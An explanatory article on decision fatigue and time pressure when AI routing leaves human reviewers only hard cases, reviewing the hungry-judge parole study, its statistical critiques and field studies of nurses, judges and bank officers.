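# Decision fatigue and time pressure when every queued case is difficult

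## What is a queue of only hard cases, and what could go wrong in it?

Many organisations decide large numbers of similar cases one at a time. Hospitals report X-rays, online platforms rule on flagged posts, and benefits agencies accept or refuse claims. When people make all the decisions, they work from a mixed queue of easy and hard cases. Under confidence-based routing, a machine classifier decides the cases on which its confidence is above a set level and sends the rest to people. These remaining cases form a hard-case queue. People then have fewer cases to decide, but they no longer get the easy ones. The question is whether they decide worse as a result, and if so, why.

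In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who automate whatever they know how to automate leave the human operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks". She argued that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts more difficult. Her operators mostly watched a machine and took over when it failed, so they lost practice and lost track of what the plant was doing. Only part of her argument applies to a reviewer with a queue of hard cases, whose working day is nearly the opposite, with no idle stretches.

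### How routing changes the queue

*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, for example, describes a workflow proposed for the United Kingdom, which has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. Software would classify some chest X-rays as normal and report them without human input, and radiologists would read the rest. In a simple version, the software estimates the probability that each X-ray is normal, and the hospital sets a threshold, say 0.95. An X-ray scored 0.97 gets an automatic report, and one scored 0.80 goes to a radiologist.

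In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) call the share of cases that the machine decides alone "coverage". At 90% coverage, people see roughly one case in ten. Designers commonly choose the coverage they want, then use held-out data to estimate the confidence threshold that produces it. The threshold therefore determines both how much work people get and how many mistakes the machine makes. Routing cases by confidence alone doesn't take the person into account. A more elaborate system, described in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), trains a second component, a "rejector", which uses samples of the expert's past decisions to choose whether the machine or the expert should decide.

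The more easy cases a queue holds, the more it changes when software removes them. In the hospitals studied in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, software could identify half of the normal films at a clinically acceptable threshold. Only 29% of the films were normal, so the reporting workload would fall by 15%. Out of every 100 films, the radiologists would still read about 85, and roughly 17% of those would be normal. Preventive screening has a higher share of normal films. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the share with any pathology at between 1% and 20%. If that share is 10% and the software clears half of the 90 normal films in every 100, the radiologist reads 55 films, of which 10 are abnormal. If it clears 81 of the 90, the radiologist reads 19, and more than half are abnormal. A queue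 of only hard cases is the extreme, and real queues will usually still contain some easy ones.

### What "hard" means

Confidence-based routing selects cases on which the machine has low confidence. A case can also be hard because it takes a person a long time, or because competent people who examine it carefully reach different answers. A case often has one of these properties without the others. A benefits claim with sixty pages of bank statements may take an hour, although any two trained officers would agree on it. Software may have low confidence on an X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner that a radiologist can see at a glance is normal. Moderators may disagree about a sarcastic post that takes ten seconds to read, and carelessness need not be the reason. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) examines cases that divided judges and treats the division as inherent in the case.

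Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared machine uncertainty with human disagreement. They ran eight image classifiers on two sets of small images that many people had labelled, one of everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10H) and one of facial expressions (FER+). They then sorted the images by whether the people were unanimous and whether the classifiers were.

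| | Objects and animals | Facial expressions |
|---|---|---|
| People and classifiers both unanimous | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| Only the classifiers split | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Only the people split | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| Both split | 13.9% | 38.5% |

The 50.4% figure overstates the disagreement, because about fifty people labelled each object image and a single dissenter was enough to count as a split. The paper's graded measure of disagreement is more informative. It runs from 0 when everyone agrees to 1 when votes spread evenly over all the labels. Among object images on which the classifiers' average confidence exceeded 0.95, it averaged 0.057, compared with 0.075 for the whole set. For faces, the figures were 0.156 and 0.247. The average for images below the threshold works out to about 0.17 for objects and 0.33 for faces. A hard-case queue built this way would therefore hold images that were, on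 average, two to three times as disputed as those the machine kept, but the machine would still decide many disputed images by itself.

With other models, the link can disappear. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments and found almost no relation between its confidence and how much human raters disagreed (a rank correlation of −0.04). The model gave a toxicity score of 0.96 to a comment that mocked its reader's "lack of a functioning brain", though only 59% of raters called it toxic. The sample deliberately over-represented disputed comments, and specialist moderation models tracked the disagreement much better, so the result applies to that model, not to machines in general. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) examined human accuracy rather than disagreement and found it only mildly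 related to machine confidence. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) compared 29 models and found that human and model-based assessments of difficulty did not reliably match either.

None of these raters was working through a professional queue, and the percentages will not transfer to one. Breast screening is a closer match. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed German radiologists who could see which examinations the software had tagged as normal. They spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged examination and 67 seconds on an untagged one. They therefore took longer when the software was less confident that an examination was normal, though the tag itself may have hurried them. A normal tag also did not guarantee that people would find a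 case easy. Of the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal in the group that used the software, 8,032 (about 5%) still went to a consensus conference, which the programme holds when at least one radiologist finds something suspicious.

Those seconds are an example of handling time, the time a reviewer spends on one case from opening it to closing it, usually counted in minutes. *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from TSPA, a professional association for people who run moderation teams, notes that the term sometimes covers the total time several reviewers spend on a case, including escalations and quality checks. A throughput target is the number of cases an employer expects a reviewer to close in an hour or a day. It implies an average handling time, since twelve cases an hour leave five minutes for each. TSPA cautions that averages suit sets of broadly similar reviews. Routing changes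 the set, so a target that was comfortable in a mixed queue may be much harder to meet once the two-minute cases are gone.

### Why decisions might get worse

If an agency introduces routing and its reviewers' error rate goes up, the reviewers may not be working any worse. Suppose they get 98% of easy cases right and 80% of hard ones. In a mixed queue where 70% of cases are easy, they are right 92.6% of the time. If routing removes every easy case, they are right 80% of the time, even though they decide each remaining case as they did before. Showing that the new queue harms judgment requires comparing the same cases, or equally hard ones, under different conditions. If there is real harm, it has three competing explanations, which people often confuse.

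Decision fatigue is the claimed change in the content or quality of decisions caused by having made many decisions before them. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, explain the reasoning behind the idea before testing it. Hard decisions take mental effort, which becomes unpleasant when prolonged, so people gather less information about the next case and rely more on what such cases usually turn out to be. Their decisions then drift towards a default, the option a reviewer falls back on when not examining a case closely, such as refusing or escalating it. An older account, ego depletion, holds that self-control and choice draw on a limited mental resource that use runs down. According to *Short-term cognitive fatigue effect on auditory temporal order judgments*, that account has fallen out of favour,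 and researchers now tend to see fatigue as a signal that a person's current goal conflicts with an alternative. On either account, errors should increase through a shift and fall after rest.

Fatigue could change many decisions but cause few errors, because relying on a default produces an error only when the default is wrong. The direction of the change is also hard to predict. Andersson and colleagues complain that the effects decision fatigue supposedly predicts are seldom obvious in advance and easy to rationalise afterwards. Even handling time could fall or rise, since a tired reviewer might ask fewer questions or take longer to understand each answer.

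Sleepiness, boredom and general mental fatigue can produce complaints similar to those of decision fatigue late in the workday. Sleepiness is the urge to sleep, which a short night causes whether or not a person has made any decisions. Boredom is a loss of interest in the task, and easy, repetitive cases may well cause more of it than puzzling ones. *Do All Paths Lead to Mental Fatigue* describes general mental fatigue as the tiredness that follows any prolonged mental exertion; decision fatigue would be the special case in which the exertion is deciding and later decisions get worse. These states can change independently. In *A Comparison of Experimental Methods to Induce Mental Fatigue*, three demanding tasks all left people more mentally tired than a control task did, but only one made them sleepier than the control task, and one of the three was no more boring than the control task. A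 study that records only the time of day cannot distinguish between these states.

Time pressure means that a reviewer has too little time for the current case, regardless of what came before it. For example, a reviewer might close a claim without reading the last twenty pages. If time pressure is causing the errors, they fall when the reviewer gets more time per case, and under a constant target they should be as common in the first hour as in the last. Rest doesn't reduce these errors unless the pace also slows.

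Extra time helps only while there is more to find in the evidence. Smith (2003), in *Course Handout*, quotes a distinction that Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow drew in 1975. They held that most tasks are resource-limited until a person has done all the processing possible, and data-limited after that. A person reaches that point early with a blurred X-ray, or with a claim that depends on an unrecorded conversation. The evidence is too weak for anyone to decide well, so errors don't increase through the shift or decrease with more time. A second X-ray might help, as might a rule about who gets the benefit of the doubt. For some contested posts, it is doubtful whether any decision can be called an error, because no fact about the post would settle the dispute.

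Routing may well collect cases of this kind. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) analyses systems in which one model passes its uncertain cases to a second model. When the right answers are themselves noisy, the first model has low confidence and passes the case on, even though the second may do no better. The analysis concerns two models, but the same reasoning applies when the second decider is a person, who would be looking at the same blurred film.

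A queue of only hard cases could combine fatigue, time pressure and weak evidence. Every decision takes effort, each case needs more minutes than the old target allows, and some of the files do not contain the answer. These problems can also be mistaken for one another. A reviewer who falls behind in the morning and rushes in the afternoon makes more errors late in the day without being tired. If the difficult cases tend to arrive late, errors caused by weak evidence will also look like fatigue. Separating the causes requires varying one thing at a time. Reviewers would judge the same cases early and late in a shift with equal minutes for each, then the same cases at the same hour with more minutes. Ordinary workplace records rarely allow these comparisons. The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from such records, in a study that found judges granted parole far more often in the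 morning and after food breaks.

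## What did the parole-board study find, and how much of it survives criticism?

Prisoners in Israel can ask a parole board for early release, and a judge rules on each request after a hearing of about six minutes. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined whether a prisoner's chances depended on how many cases the judge had heard since the last break. The study found a very strong relationship, but researchers still disagree about whether the judges' fatigue caused it.

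### What the records showed

The study covered 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. Their two boards handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. The judges had 22.5 years of experience on average, and a criminologist and a social worker advised them. Most of the prisoners asked for parole, while about a fifth asked for something smaller, such as the removal of a tracking device. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, in three sessions separated by a mid-morning snack and lunch.

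The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session. The share fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break. Over the whole period they refused 64.2% of requests, but nearly half of these refusals were postponements, typically for about a month. Danziger and colleagues counted postponements as refusals because the prisoner stayed in prison on the same terms, but a ruling against a prisoner late in a session often only delayed the decision.

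To check whether differences between the cases explained the pattern, the researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome while holding the others constant. They allowed each judge a different general leniency and controlled for the severity of the crime, the months served, earlier imprisonments, the availability of a rehabilitation programme, and the prisoner's sex and nationality. The effect of case order remained. They also considered whether judges had a daily quota of releases in mind. If so, many grants early in the day should have made later grants less likely, but judges who had granted a larger share of requests so far that day were more likely to grant the next one.

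The argument that the judges' state caused the decline works only if the order of cases was arbitrary. Danziger and colleagues gave reasons to think it was. Judges chose when to take a break, but they knew nothing about the next case until the prisoner appeared and a clerk supplied the details. With rare exceptions, the order depended on when the prisoners' attorneys arrived, and the attorneys waited in a room from which they could not follow the hearings. If this is right, the cases at the start and end of a session should be alike on average.

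Danziger and colleagues only speculated that repeated rulings depleted the judges' mental resources and led them to fall back on refusal as the default. Refusing did seem easier, since unfavourable rulings averaged 5.21 minutes and 47 written words, compared with 7.37 minutes and 90 words for favourable ones. When a regression included both the number of cases heard and the minutes elapsed in the session, only the number of cases mattered, which hinted that deciding cases tired the judges more than time in session did. This is weak evidence, however, because the two measures rose together so closely. The researchers did not measure the judges' mental resources or mood, and they could not separate the effects of rest and food because the judges ate in every break.

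The study also did not measure whether any ruling was correct. If the order of cases was arbitrary, the judges treated similar prisoners differently, but we can't tell from that whether they were too harsh before lunch or too lenient after it.

### Did the weaker cases come last?

Later that year, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, disputed that cases were heard in an arbitrary order. They examined the original data and another 227 decisions from 12 hearing days, and interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a parole judge and three attorneys. They learned that boards tried to finish all cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last within a session. *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, a review of the dispute by Chatziathanasiou (2022), quotes figures from their letter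 showing that unrepresented prisoners made up about a third of cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with counsel. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their strongest cases first.

On these figures, representation alone could explain only part of the decline. Even if every session began with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented ones, the success rate would fall from 35% to 15%, far less than the fall from 65% to nearly zero. The order of cases could explain the whole decline only if the boards also heard stronger cases earlier for other reasons, such as the lawyers' choices.

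Danziger and colleagues replied that case order and meal breaks still predicted the rulings after they added legal representation to their regressions. Chatziathanasiou finds the reply incomplete because it did not report whether the effect had become smaller. The reply also used data from only five of the 50 days to answer the claim about prisons. Another weakness is that controlling for a roughly measured variable may not remove its full influence, a point Glöckner (2016) makes about statistical controls in general in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*. For example, a record that a prisoner had a lawyer does not show how strong the lawyer's case was.

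Two of the original researchers have since studied new records from the same parole system. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, a discussion paper, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 rulings from 82 days in 2005, 2006 and 2008. They found a weaker decline than the original study, from about 60% to about 30%. With controls, each later position in a session lowered the chance of parole by 1.38 percentage points, or about 14 points over ten cases. They suggest that part of the difference may arise because the original graph left out the last 5% of cases in each session. They also excluded postponed rulings, which the original study had counted as refusals and which became more common later in a session.

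The new records confirm that prisoners without a lawyer tended to come later. A lawyer was present about 17 percentage points more often in the first three cases of a session than in later ones, and prisoners with a lawyer had an 18-point higher chance of parole. Multiplying the two suggests that representation would explain only roughly 3 points of the gap in parole rates between early and later cases. Meier and colleagues also found a decline when they analysed represented and unrepresented prisoners separately. Representation therefore seems to be a minor part of the explanation, at least in this second set of records.

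The boards could still have sorted cases by something that nobody recorded, and accounts of how the order was set conflict. According to the 2011 study, the order depended on when attorneys arrived, which leaves unclear how prisoners without an attorney got their places. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's interviewees said cases were grouped by prison and by whether the prisoner had an attorney. Officials told the 2025 team that the prison service set the order at random.

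Meier and colleagues mainly studied what happened to the prisoners afterwards, and found that those who appeared later were more likely to return to prison, by about one percentage point for each position. If the order was arbitrary, this suggests that the additional refusals did harm, since prisoners who missed parole because of their place in the queue reoffended more. But the same pattern would appear without any fatigue if the boards tended to hear riskier prisoners later, because judges would refuse more of them and more of them would reoffend. However, 11 of the 12 case characteristics that Meier and colleagues checked were evenly spread across positions. They also estimated that unrecorded differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to account for the results. That makes this explanation less likely, though the estimate assumes that the recorded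 characteristics are a fair guide to the unrecorded ones.

### How the timing of breaks can produce the curve

Even if cases arrive in random order, a judge who never tires can appear to become harsher before each break. Glöckner showed this with a computer simulation of 10,000 randomly ordered cases, 36% of them favourable, as in the original data. He drew each case's duration from a distribution averaging 7.37 minutes for favourable cases and 5.21 for unfavourable ones. The simulated judge works through the cases in order, with 60 minutes per session. If the next case would take her past the limit, she stops and begins the next session with it. She makes no errors, and her earlier rulings don't affect later ones.

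The share of favourable rulings nevertheless falls steeply towards the end of her sessions. With 15 minutes left, almost any case fits, so about 36% of the cases she could hear are favourable. With 5 minutes left, only 12% of favourable cases are short enough, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. Of every 100 possible next cases, she could finish about 4 of the 36 favourable ones and 29 of the 64 unfavourable ones, so only about 13% of the cases that fit are favourable. Less time tends to remain at later positions in a session, so the average share of favourable rulings falls with position.

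The same rule explains the recovery after a break. A case the judge puts off is more likely than usual to be long, and so to be favourable. It becomes the first case of the next session, where it raises the success rate above 36%. The simulated sessions began at about 45%, a substantial jump but well below the 65% in the real data.

For this to happen, the judge needs some idea of how long the next case will take, but not of how she will decide it. Chatziathanasiou suggests that a thick file or a note from a clerk would be enough. Danziger and colleagues report that the judges did not receive the details in advance, which makes such clues unlikely. Glöckner accepts that foresight is a strong assumption, and he ran another version in which the judge has none, starts every case that comes, and stops once she has passed the limit. By itself, this rule produces no decline, because the length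 of a case no longer affects whether she hears it in that session.

A decline reappeared when he added two features of the original study. He removed the last 5% of rulings in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done for their graph, and he made each ruling slightly more likely to match the one before it. Time is more likely to run out during a long case, and favourable rulings tend to take longer, so removing the end of each session removes more favourable rulings than unfavourable ones. The resulting artefact was much smaller, a drop of roughly 15%. Glöckner estimated that time management could account for a drop of 15% to 45%, depending on how much foresight the real judges had.

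He acknowledges that this leaves part of the finding unexplained. The real judges were also lenient at the start of the day, and a case left over from the previous session is unlikely to be the reason, because it would have had to wait overnight and might have gone to a different panel. The simulation also doesn't easily explain why parole became less likely as time passed as well as with the number of cases.

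Meier and colleagues tested the explanation on their new records. If judges put off long cases until after a break, hearings should be longer at the start of a session. They found almost no relation between position and length, with each later position adding 0.04 minutes and a margin of error several times larger. The decline shrank but remained when they removed the first three or last three cases of each session, and it hardly changed when they removed the last five minutes. Scheduling before breaks therefore explains at most part of the decline in those records. The tests cannot show what happened in the original sample, where the decline was much steeper.

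### Is the effect too large to be fatigue?

Psychologists often express effect sizes as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.8 is large. For yes-or-no outcomes, *d* can be calculated from the odds. If the success rate falls from 65% to 5%, the odds fall from about 1.86 to about 0.053, a ratio of 35, which Glöckner converts to a *d* of 1.96. Laboratory estimates of *d* for mental depletion ranged from −0.10 to 0.25 after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

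In a 2017 blog post, *Impossibly hungry judges*, the psychologist Daniel Lakens argued that no psychological mechanism could produce an effect this large. A *d* of 2 is about the difference in height between 21-year-old men and women in the Netherlands, some 13 centimetres. If hunger or fatigue affected minds that much, he wrote, people would have noticed long ago and organised life around it, for example by not scheduling lessons or surgery before lunch. He also searched a large review of social psychology findings for effects of similar size. Most of those that came close were nearly true by definition, such as the finding that groups reject people who deviate from them. In his view, researchers should dismiss the parole finding unless someone can explain how such a large effect is possible.

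The argument is stronger against the idea that depletion caused the entire decline than against the idea that fatigue contributed something. Sorting can produce differences of any size because it changes which cases a judge hears rather than how the judge thinks, so a curve that steep is a reason to suspect sorting. Glöckner notes, however, that a day of real hearings might tire people more than a short laboratory task does. The weaker decline in the 2025 paper, from 60% to 30%, is also easier to believe. It changes the odds by a factor of 3.5, and the same conversion gives a *d* of about 0.7. That is far above the laboratory estimates but below the range that Lakens calls impossible.

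### Does granting parole wear judges down more than refusing it?

As well as a decline within each session and a recovery after each break, the depletion account predicts that recent grants lower the next prisoner's chances. On this account, granting parole takes more mental effort than refusing it, because changing a prisoner's situation requires more justification than leaving it alone. A judge who has granted three of the four cases since the break should therefore be more depleted, and less likely to grant the fifth, than if she had refused all four. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019) tested this prediction on the original data in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*.

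When they analysed all eight judges together, they found the reverse. Each earlier grant in the session raised the chance of another, holding the number of cases heard constant. Their estimates imply that each refusal lowered the odds of parole in the next case by about a third, while each grant lowered them by only about 6%. If depletion were responsible, refusing parole would have to be more exhausting than granting it. Danziger and colleagues reported a similar positive relation in 2011, but treated it only as evidence against a quota.

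Differences between judges could produce this result even if past grants have no effect on new ones. Suppose one judge's willingness to grant parole declines slowly during a session and another's declines fast. By the middle of the session, the first judge will have granted more requests and will also be more likely to grant the next. If an analysis assumes the same rate of decline for both, past grants will appear to encourage new ones. Daljord and colleagues therefore estimated the relation separately for each judge. On average, it was about half as strong. It was positive for five judges, and clearly so for two. For the other three it was negative, as the theory predicts, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

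From the three predictions together, they concluded that one of the eight judges fitted the theory and two strongly contradicted it. The evidence on the other five was inconclusive, though one of them showed no sign of an order effect. Rulings averaged only about 140 per judge, so they could not draw more precise conclusions. The analysis also depends on the order of cases being arbitrary. If it wasn't, the grouping of cases could explain runs of grants, because a board that hears similar cases together, such as several strong ones from one lawyer, will tend to grant several requests in a row.

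The reanalysis counts against a specific theory, in which people tire because they depart from the default. It does not rule out that every hearing is equally tiring, whatever the judge decides. Daljord and colleagues point out that this more general theory is much harder to test, since it could predict more grants as easily as more refusals.

Their regressions partly answer one of Glöckner's points. They used all 1,112 rulings, including the last 5% of each session, and parole still became less likely as the number of cases heard increased. The choice of which rulings to plot therefore cannot fully explain the decline, although a judge who avoids long cases before a break would still produce one.

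### What the dispute means for a review queue

The records support the claim that prisoners who appeared late in a session did worse, but they are much weaker evidence that tired judges were the reason. This matters because people often cite the study as a reason to automate legal decisions, on the grounds that machines do not get hungry. Chatziathanasiou warns against this use, arguing that if legislators had handed parole decisions to an algorithm because of the study, they would have introduced new risks without fixing an existing problem. He also worries that exaggerated claims about judges damage public trust in courts, and notes that far-right politicians in Germany have cited the effect to demand harsher sentences and less funding for judges.

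His own conclusion, that there is no hungry-judge effect, goes further than the evidence. Glöckner showed that a rational judge could produce much of the pattern, but didn't show that these judges were rational, and the 2025 records contain a decline that neither lawyers nor breaks seem to explain fully. The warning doesn't depend on that conclusion, though. An argument for automation that relies on fatigue needs evidence that fatigue was the cause. Under confidence-based routing, it also needs evidence about the difficult cases that judges would still have to decide.

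The parole study contains no evidence about queues in which every case is difficult. The boards worked from a mixed queue, in which hearings lasted six minutes on average and as long as 40. None of the analyses compared a run of difficult hearings with a run that included easy ones. If fatigue caused some of the decline, a queue of only difficult cases might make it steeper.

The statistical lesson carries over more easily. Order effects can appear without fatigue whenever a case's difficulty affects both how long it takes and how it is likely to end. In an invented benefits office, half the claims take 10 minutes and half take 30. A reviewer approves 20% of the short claims and 60% of the long ones, for an average of 40%. In the last 20 minutes of her shift, she starts only short claims, so her approval rate falls to 20%. The long claim she put off becomes the first of the next morning,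 with a 60% chance of approval. To a manager who plots approvals by time of day, she will seem to start generously and become harsher as she tires, although she judges every claim the same way. If approvals were quicker than refusals, the same habit would make her seem more lenient towards the end.

Queues of hard cases may be especially prone to this illusion. The choice of what to fit in before a break affects mainly the last case, which is one of ten in an hour of six-minute cases but one of three in an hour of 20-minute cases. A reviewer who can see a file's length before opening it also has the foresight that Glöckner had to assume for his judge. To look for fatigue in such a queue, an organisation would have to assign cases in random order, prevent reviewers from skipping or postponing them, and keep the last case of every session in the analysis, even if it ran past the break.

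## Do other professionals decide differently as their shift wears on?

Researchers have also looked for decision fatigue outside parole boards, in the work records of nurses, surgeons, bank officers, financial analysts and other judges. In most of these studies, they check whether decisions change with a measure that should rise with fatigue, such as the hour of the day or the number of cases since the last break. Many of the studies report a change, but the one best designed to separate fatigue from other explanations found almost none.

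*Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (Allan, Johnston and colleagues, 2019) found that nurses on a Scottish medical helpline became more cautious the longer they went without a break. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) found that a bank's credit officers turned down more requests around midday. *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior* (Hemrajani and Hobert, 2024) found that traffic court judges dismissed fewer charges late in a session. Results were mixed for judges in a large American city in *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022) and for Israeli army doctors in *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026). Andersson and colleagues found no effect among nurses on a Swedish helpline. Other research covers surgeons (Persson and others,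 2019, cited by Andersson and colleagues) and analysts' forecasts of company earnings (Hirshleifer and others, one of 23 studies summarised in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* by Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026).

| Study and setting | Sample | Proxy for fatigue | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allan and colleagues: Scottish nurse helpline | 3,948 calls, 150 nurses | Calls or hours since a break | Odds of a cautious referral rose 5.5% per call | Busy periods may bring more urgent calls |
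| Baer and Schnall: bank | 26,501 requests, 30 officers | Hour of day | Approvals about 4 points lower around midday | No record of breaks |
| Hirshleifer and others, in Choudhury and Saravanan: financial analysts | 386,924 forecasts | Forecasts already issued that day | Accuracy fell | Analysts choose the order |
| Persson and others, in Andersson and colleagues: orthopaedic clinic | 848 patients | Place in a half-day shift | Share booked for surgery fell from about 40% to 20% | Appointment order may reflect patients' needs |
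| Hemrajani and Hobert: Arkansas traffic courts | 16,513 charges | Hours since the session began | Dismissals fell from about 30% to under 18% at first hearings, with no change in trials | Only court staff vouch that case order was arbitrary |
| Shroff and Vamvourellis: American arraignments | 96,318 hearings, 41 judges | Time of day, meal breaks | Releases fell about 6 points before meals and did not recover after them | Unrecorded differences between cases |
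| Gutman and colleagues: Israeli army clinics | 2 million visits, 317 doctors | Hour of day | Fewer sick notes, more emergency referrals, no trend in antibiotics | No adjustment for patients' conditions |
| Andersson and colleagues: Swedish nurse helpline | At most 9,648 calls per test, out of 231,076 | Hours on shift, breaks | No clear change | No direct measure of fatigue |

### Why the hour of the day is a poor proxy

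The hour of the day is a convenient stand-in for fatigue because almost every work record has a time stamp. But the cases that arrive at nine in the morning often differ from those that arrive at four in the afternoon, so decisions may change over the day even if fatigue has no effect.

The American arraignment records show how much this can matter. At an arraignment, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial or to set conditions, usually bail. Release rates fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 in the morning, similar to the decline in the parole study. But the law required a hearing within 24 hours of arrest, and courts mostly heard cases in order of arrest, so the mix of charges, lawyers and courtrooms changed over the day. After adjusting for these differences, the defendant's record, the judge and other factors, Shroff and Vamvourellis estimated that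 release rates fell by about 6 points between 10am and the 1pm lunch break, and by about the same between 6pm and the 9:15pm dinner break. The adjusted rates stayed level in the sessions after lunch and after dinner.

Gutman and colleagues adjusted for each doctor's general habits, but not for what was wrong with the patients. Army doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of visits in the hour from 8am and 8.0% in the hour from 4pm, which the researchers interpret as a sign of fatigue. But soldiers who wake up ill have a good reason to see the doctor early, and by 4pm little of the working day is left to miss.

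People could have misread the Swedish helpline records in the same way. Nurses there rate the urgency of each call on a five-level scale. They gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8am, 19.3% at around 6pm and 21.1% at around midnight. In the afternoon and night shifts, nurses also seemed to give the highest rating more often with each call they took. Andersson and colleagues remark that it would have been easy to present this, in good faith, as evidence of decision fatigue. They think a change in the callers is a more likely cause. For example, different people may ring once local clinics have closed.

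The hour of a decision is also a poor guide to how long the person making it has been working. The bank's credit officers started between 8am and 10am and usually went to lunch between 1pm and 3pm. At half past one, one officer might have just eaten while another was in her fifth hour of work. Baer and Schnall dealt better with differences between cases. Software set the order of the requests, and once the analysis accounted for the known risks, the hour of the decision had little relation to whether customers later repaid. Weaker requests are therefore unlikely to explain the midday dip. It could still come from something else that happens in a bank around lunchtime, such as interruptions or hurry.

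### Do decisions change back after a break?

Checking whether nurses' decisions recover after a twenty-minute break is a better test, because the mix of helpline callers should not change much in that time.

On the Scottish helpline, nurses assessed callers' symptoms and decided where to send them. Allan and colleagues counted a decision as cautious if it sent the caller to another health professional within 12 hours. This is a natural default for a nurse in doubt, since someone else will soon examine the patient. Nurses made cautious decisions in 78% of calls. The odds of a cautious decision rose by 5.5% with each call since the nurse's last break, or by 20.5% with each hour. On average, the estimated probability rose from 75.4% just after one break to 82.0% just before the next, about two hours later. The total number of calls or hours since the start of the shift made no difference. The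 researchers therefore conclude that frequent short breaks might do more good than shorter shifts.

Nurses could not choose their calls and had limited control over their breaks, so they could not have put off certain cases until later. But busy periods might have produced the same pattern. The researchers counted any gap of at least 15 minutes between calls as a break, so long runs without a break would tend to occur when the helpline was busy. At peak times, the service also put urgent calls through first and had nurses ring less urgent callers back later, and the study left out these return calls. The remaining calls would therefore be more urgent than usual, and nurses would be right to refer more of them. The analysis controlled for the hour of the day but not for how busy the line was on a given day, and the researchers had no data on what callers reported.

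The arraignment judges had 75 minutes for lunch and no other formal break in the daytime shift. They released defendants at almost the same rate in the half hour after lunch as in the half hour before it. The difference was 0.5 percentage points, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 3. The cases before and after lunch were similar in their recorded characteristics. If tiredness had caused the decline during the morning, a long rest and a meal should have reversed at least some of it. The release rate did not clearly change after dinner either, although the judges sometimes worked through that break.

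Shroff and Vamvourellis also considered a different default, that tired judges might go along with the prosecutor. In 39,157 cases, judges did not agree with prosecutors' requests more often as a session went on. However, they set bail in only 57% of the cases in which prosecutors asked for it, so it is doubtful that agreeing was their default. Which judge heard a case mattered more than when in the session it was heard. For cases with the same recorded characteristics, release rates varied between judges with a standard deviation of almost 10 percentage points.

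### The Swedish test

Andersson and colleagues tried to prevent these problems. Their study is a registered report, which means a journal reviewed and accepted the hypotheses and methods before the researchers had access to the data. They explored 203,100 decisions from 2019 and 2020 to find fair comparisons, then set their rules and applied them to 231,076 new calls that 174 nurses handled in the autumns of 2021 and 2022. Two of the researchers, Persson and Tinghög, also co-wrote the 2019 paper that found a decline in surgery bookings.

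The work seems likely to tire people. In a typical shift of six to eight hours, a nurse takes about 21 calls, with an average of less than five minutes between them. She has a half-hour lunch break and one or two 15-minute breaks. The system assigns callers to nurses almost at random.

The main comparison relies on the overlap between the morning and afternoon shifts, from about 1pm to 5pm. In those hours, nurses who are finishing a shift and nurses who have just started one take calls from the same pool of patients. When they took these calls, the morning nurses had been at work for an average of 6.5 hours and had handled 25.6 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and 4.2 calls for the afternoon nurses. Time of day cannot explain a difference between the two groups, because both worked the same hours of the overlap. Differences between callers cannot explain it either, because calls are assigned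 almost at random. Most nurses worked both kinds of shift, so the groups should not differ much in temperament or training.

For the break comparison, the team looked for stretches in which a nurse took at least five calls both before and after a break of 8 to 40 minutes, and otherwise went no more than five minutes between calls.

The team made two predictions for each comparison. The first was that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings. A high rating is a safe choice when serious illness seems unlikely but ruling it out would take more questions. The second was that tired nurses would rely more on a personal default, defined as the rating a nurse gave most often for that type of complaint. The strict selection rules left far fewer calls than the full total, at most 9,648 for the overlap comparison and 3,794 for the break comparison.

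| Comparison | Outcome | Estimated effect of more fatigue (95% interval) | Bayes factor in favour of no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift overlap | Urgency rating | *d* = 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) | 22 |
| Shift overlap | Use of personal default | Odds ratio 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| Before and after breaks | Urgency rating | *d* = −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 |
| Before and after breaks | Use of personal default | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |

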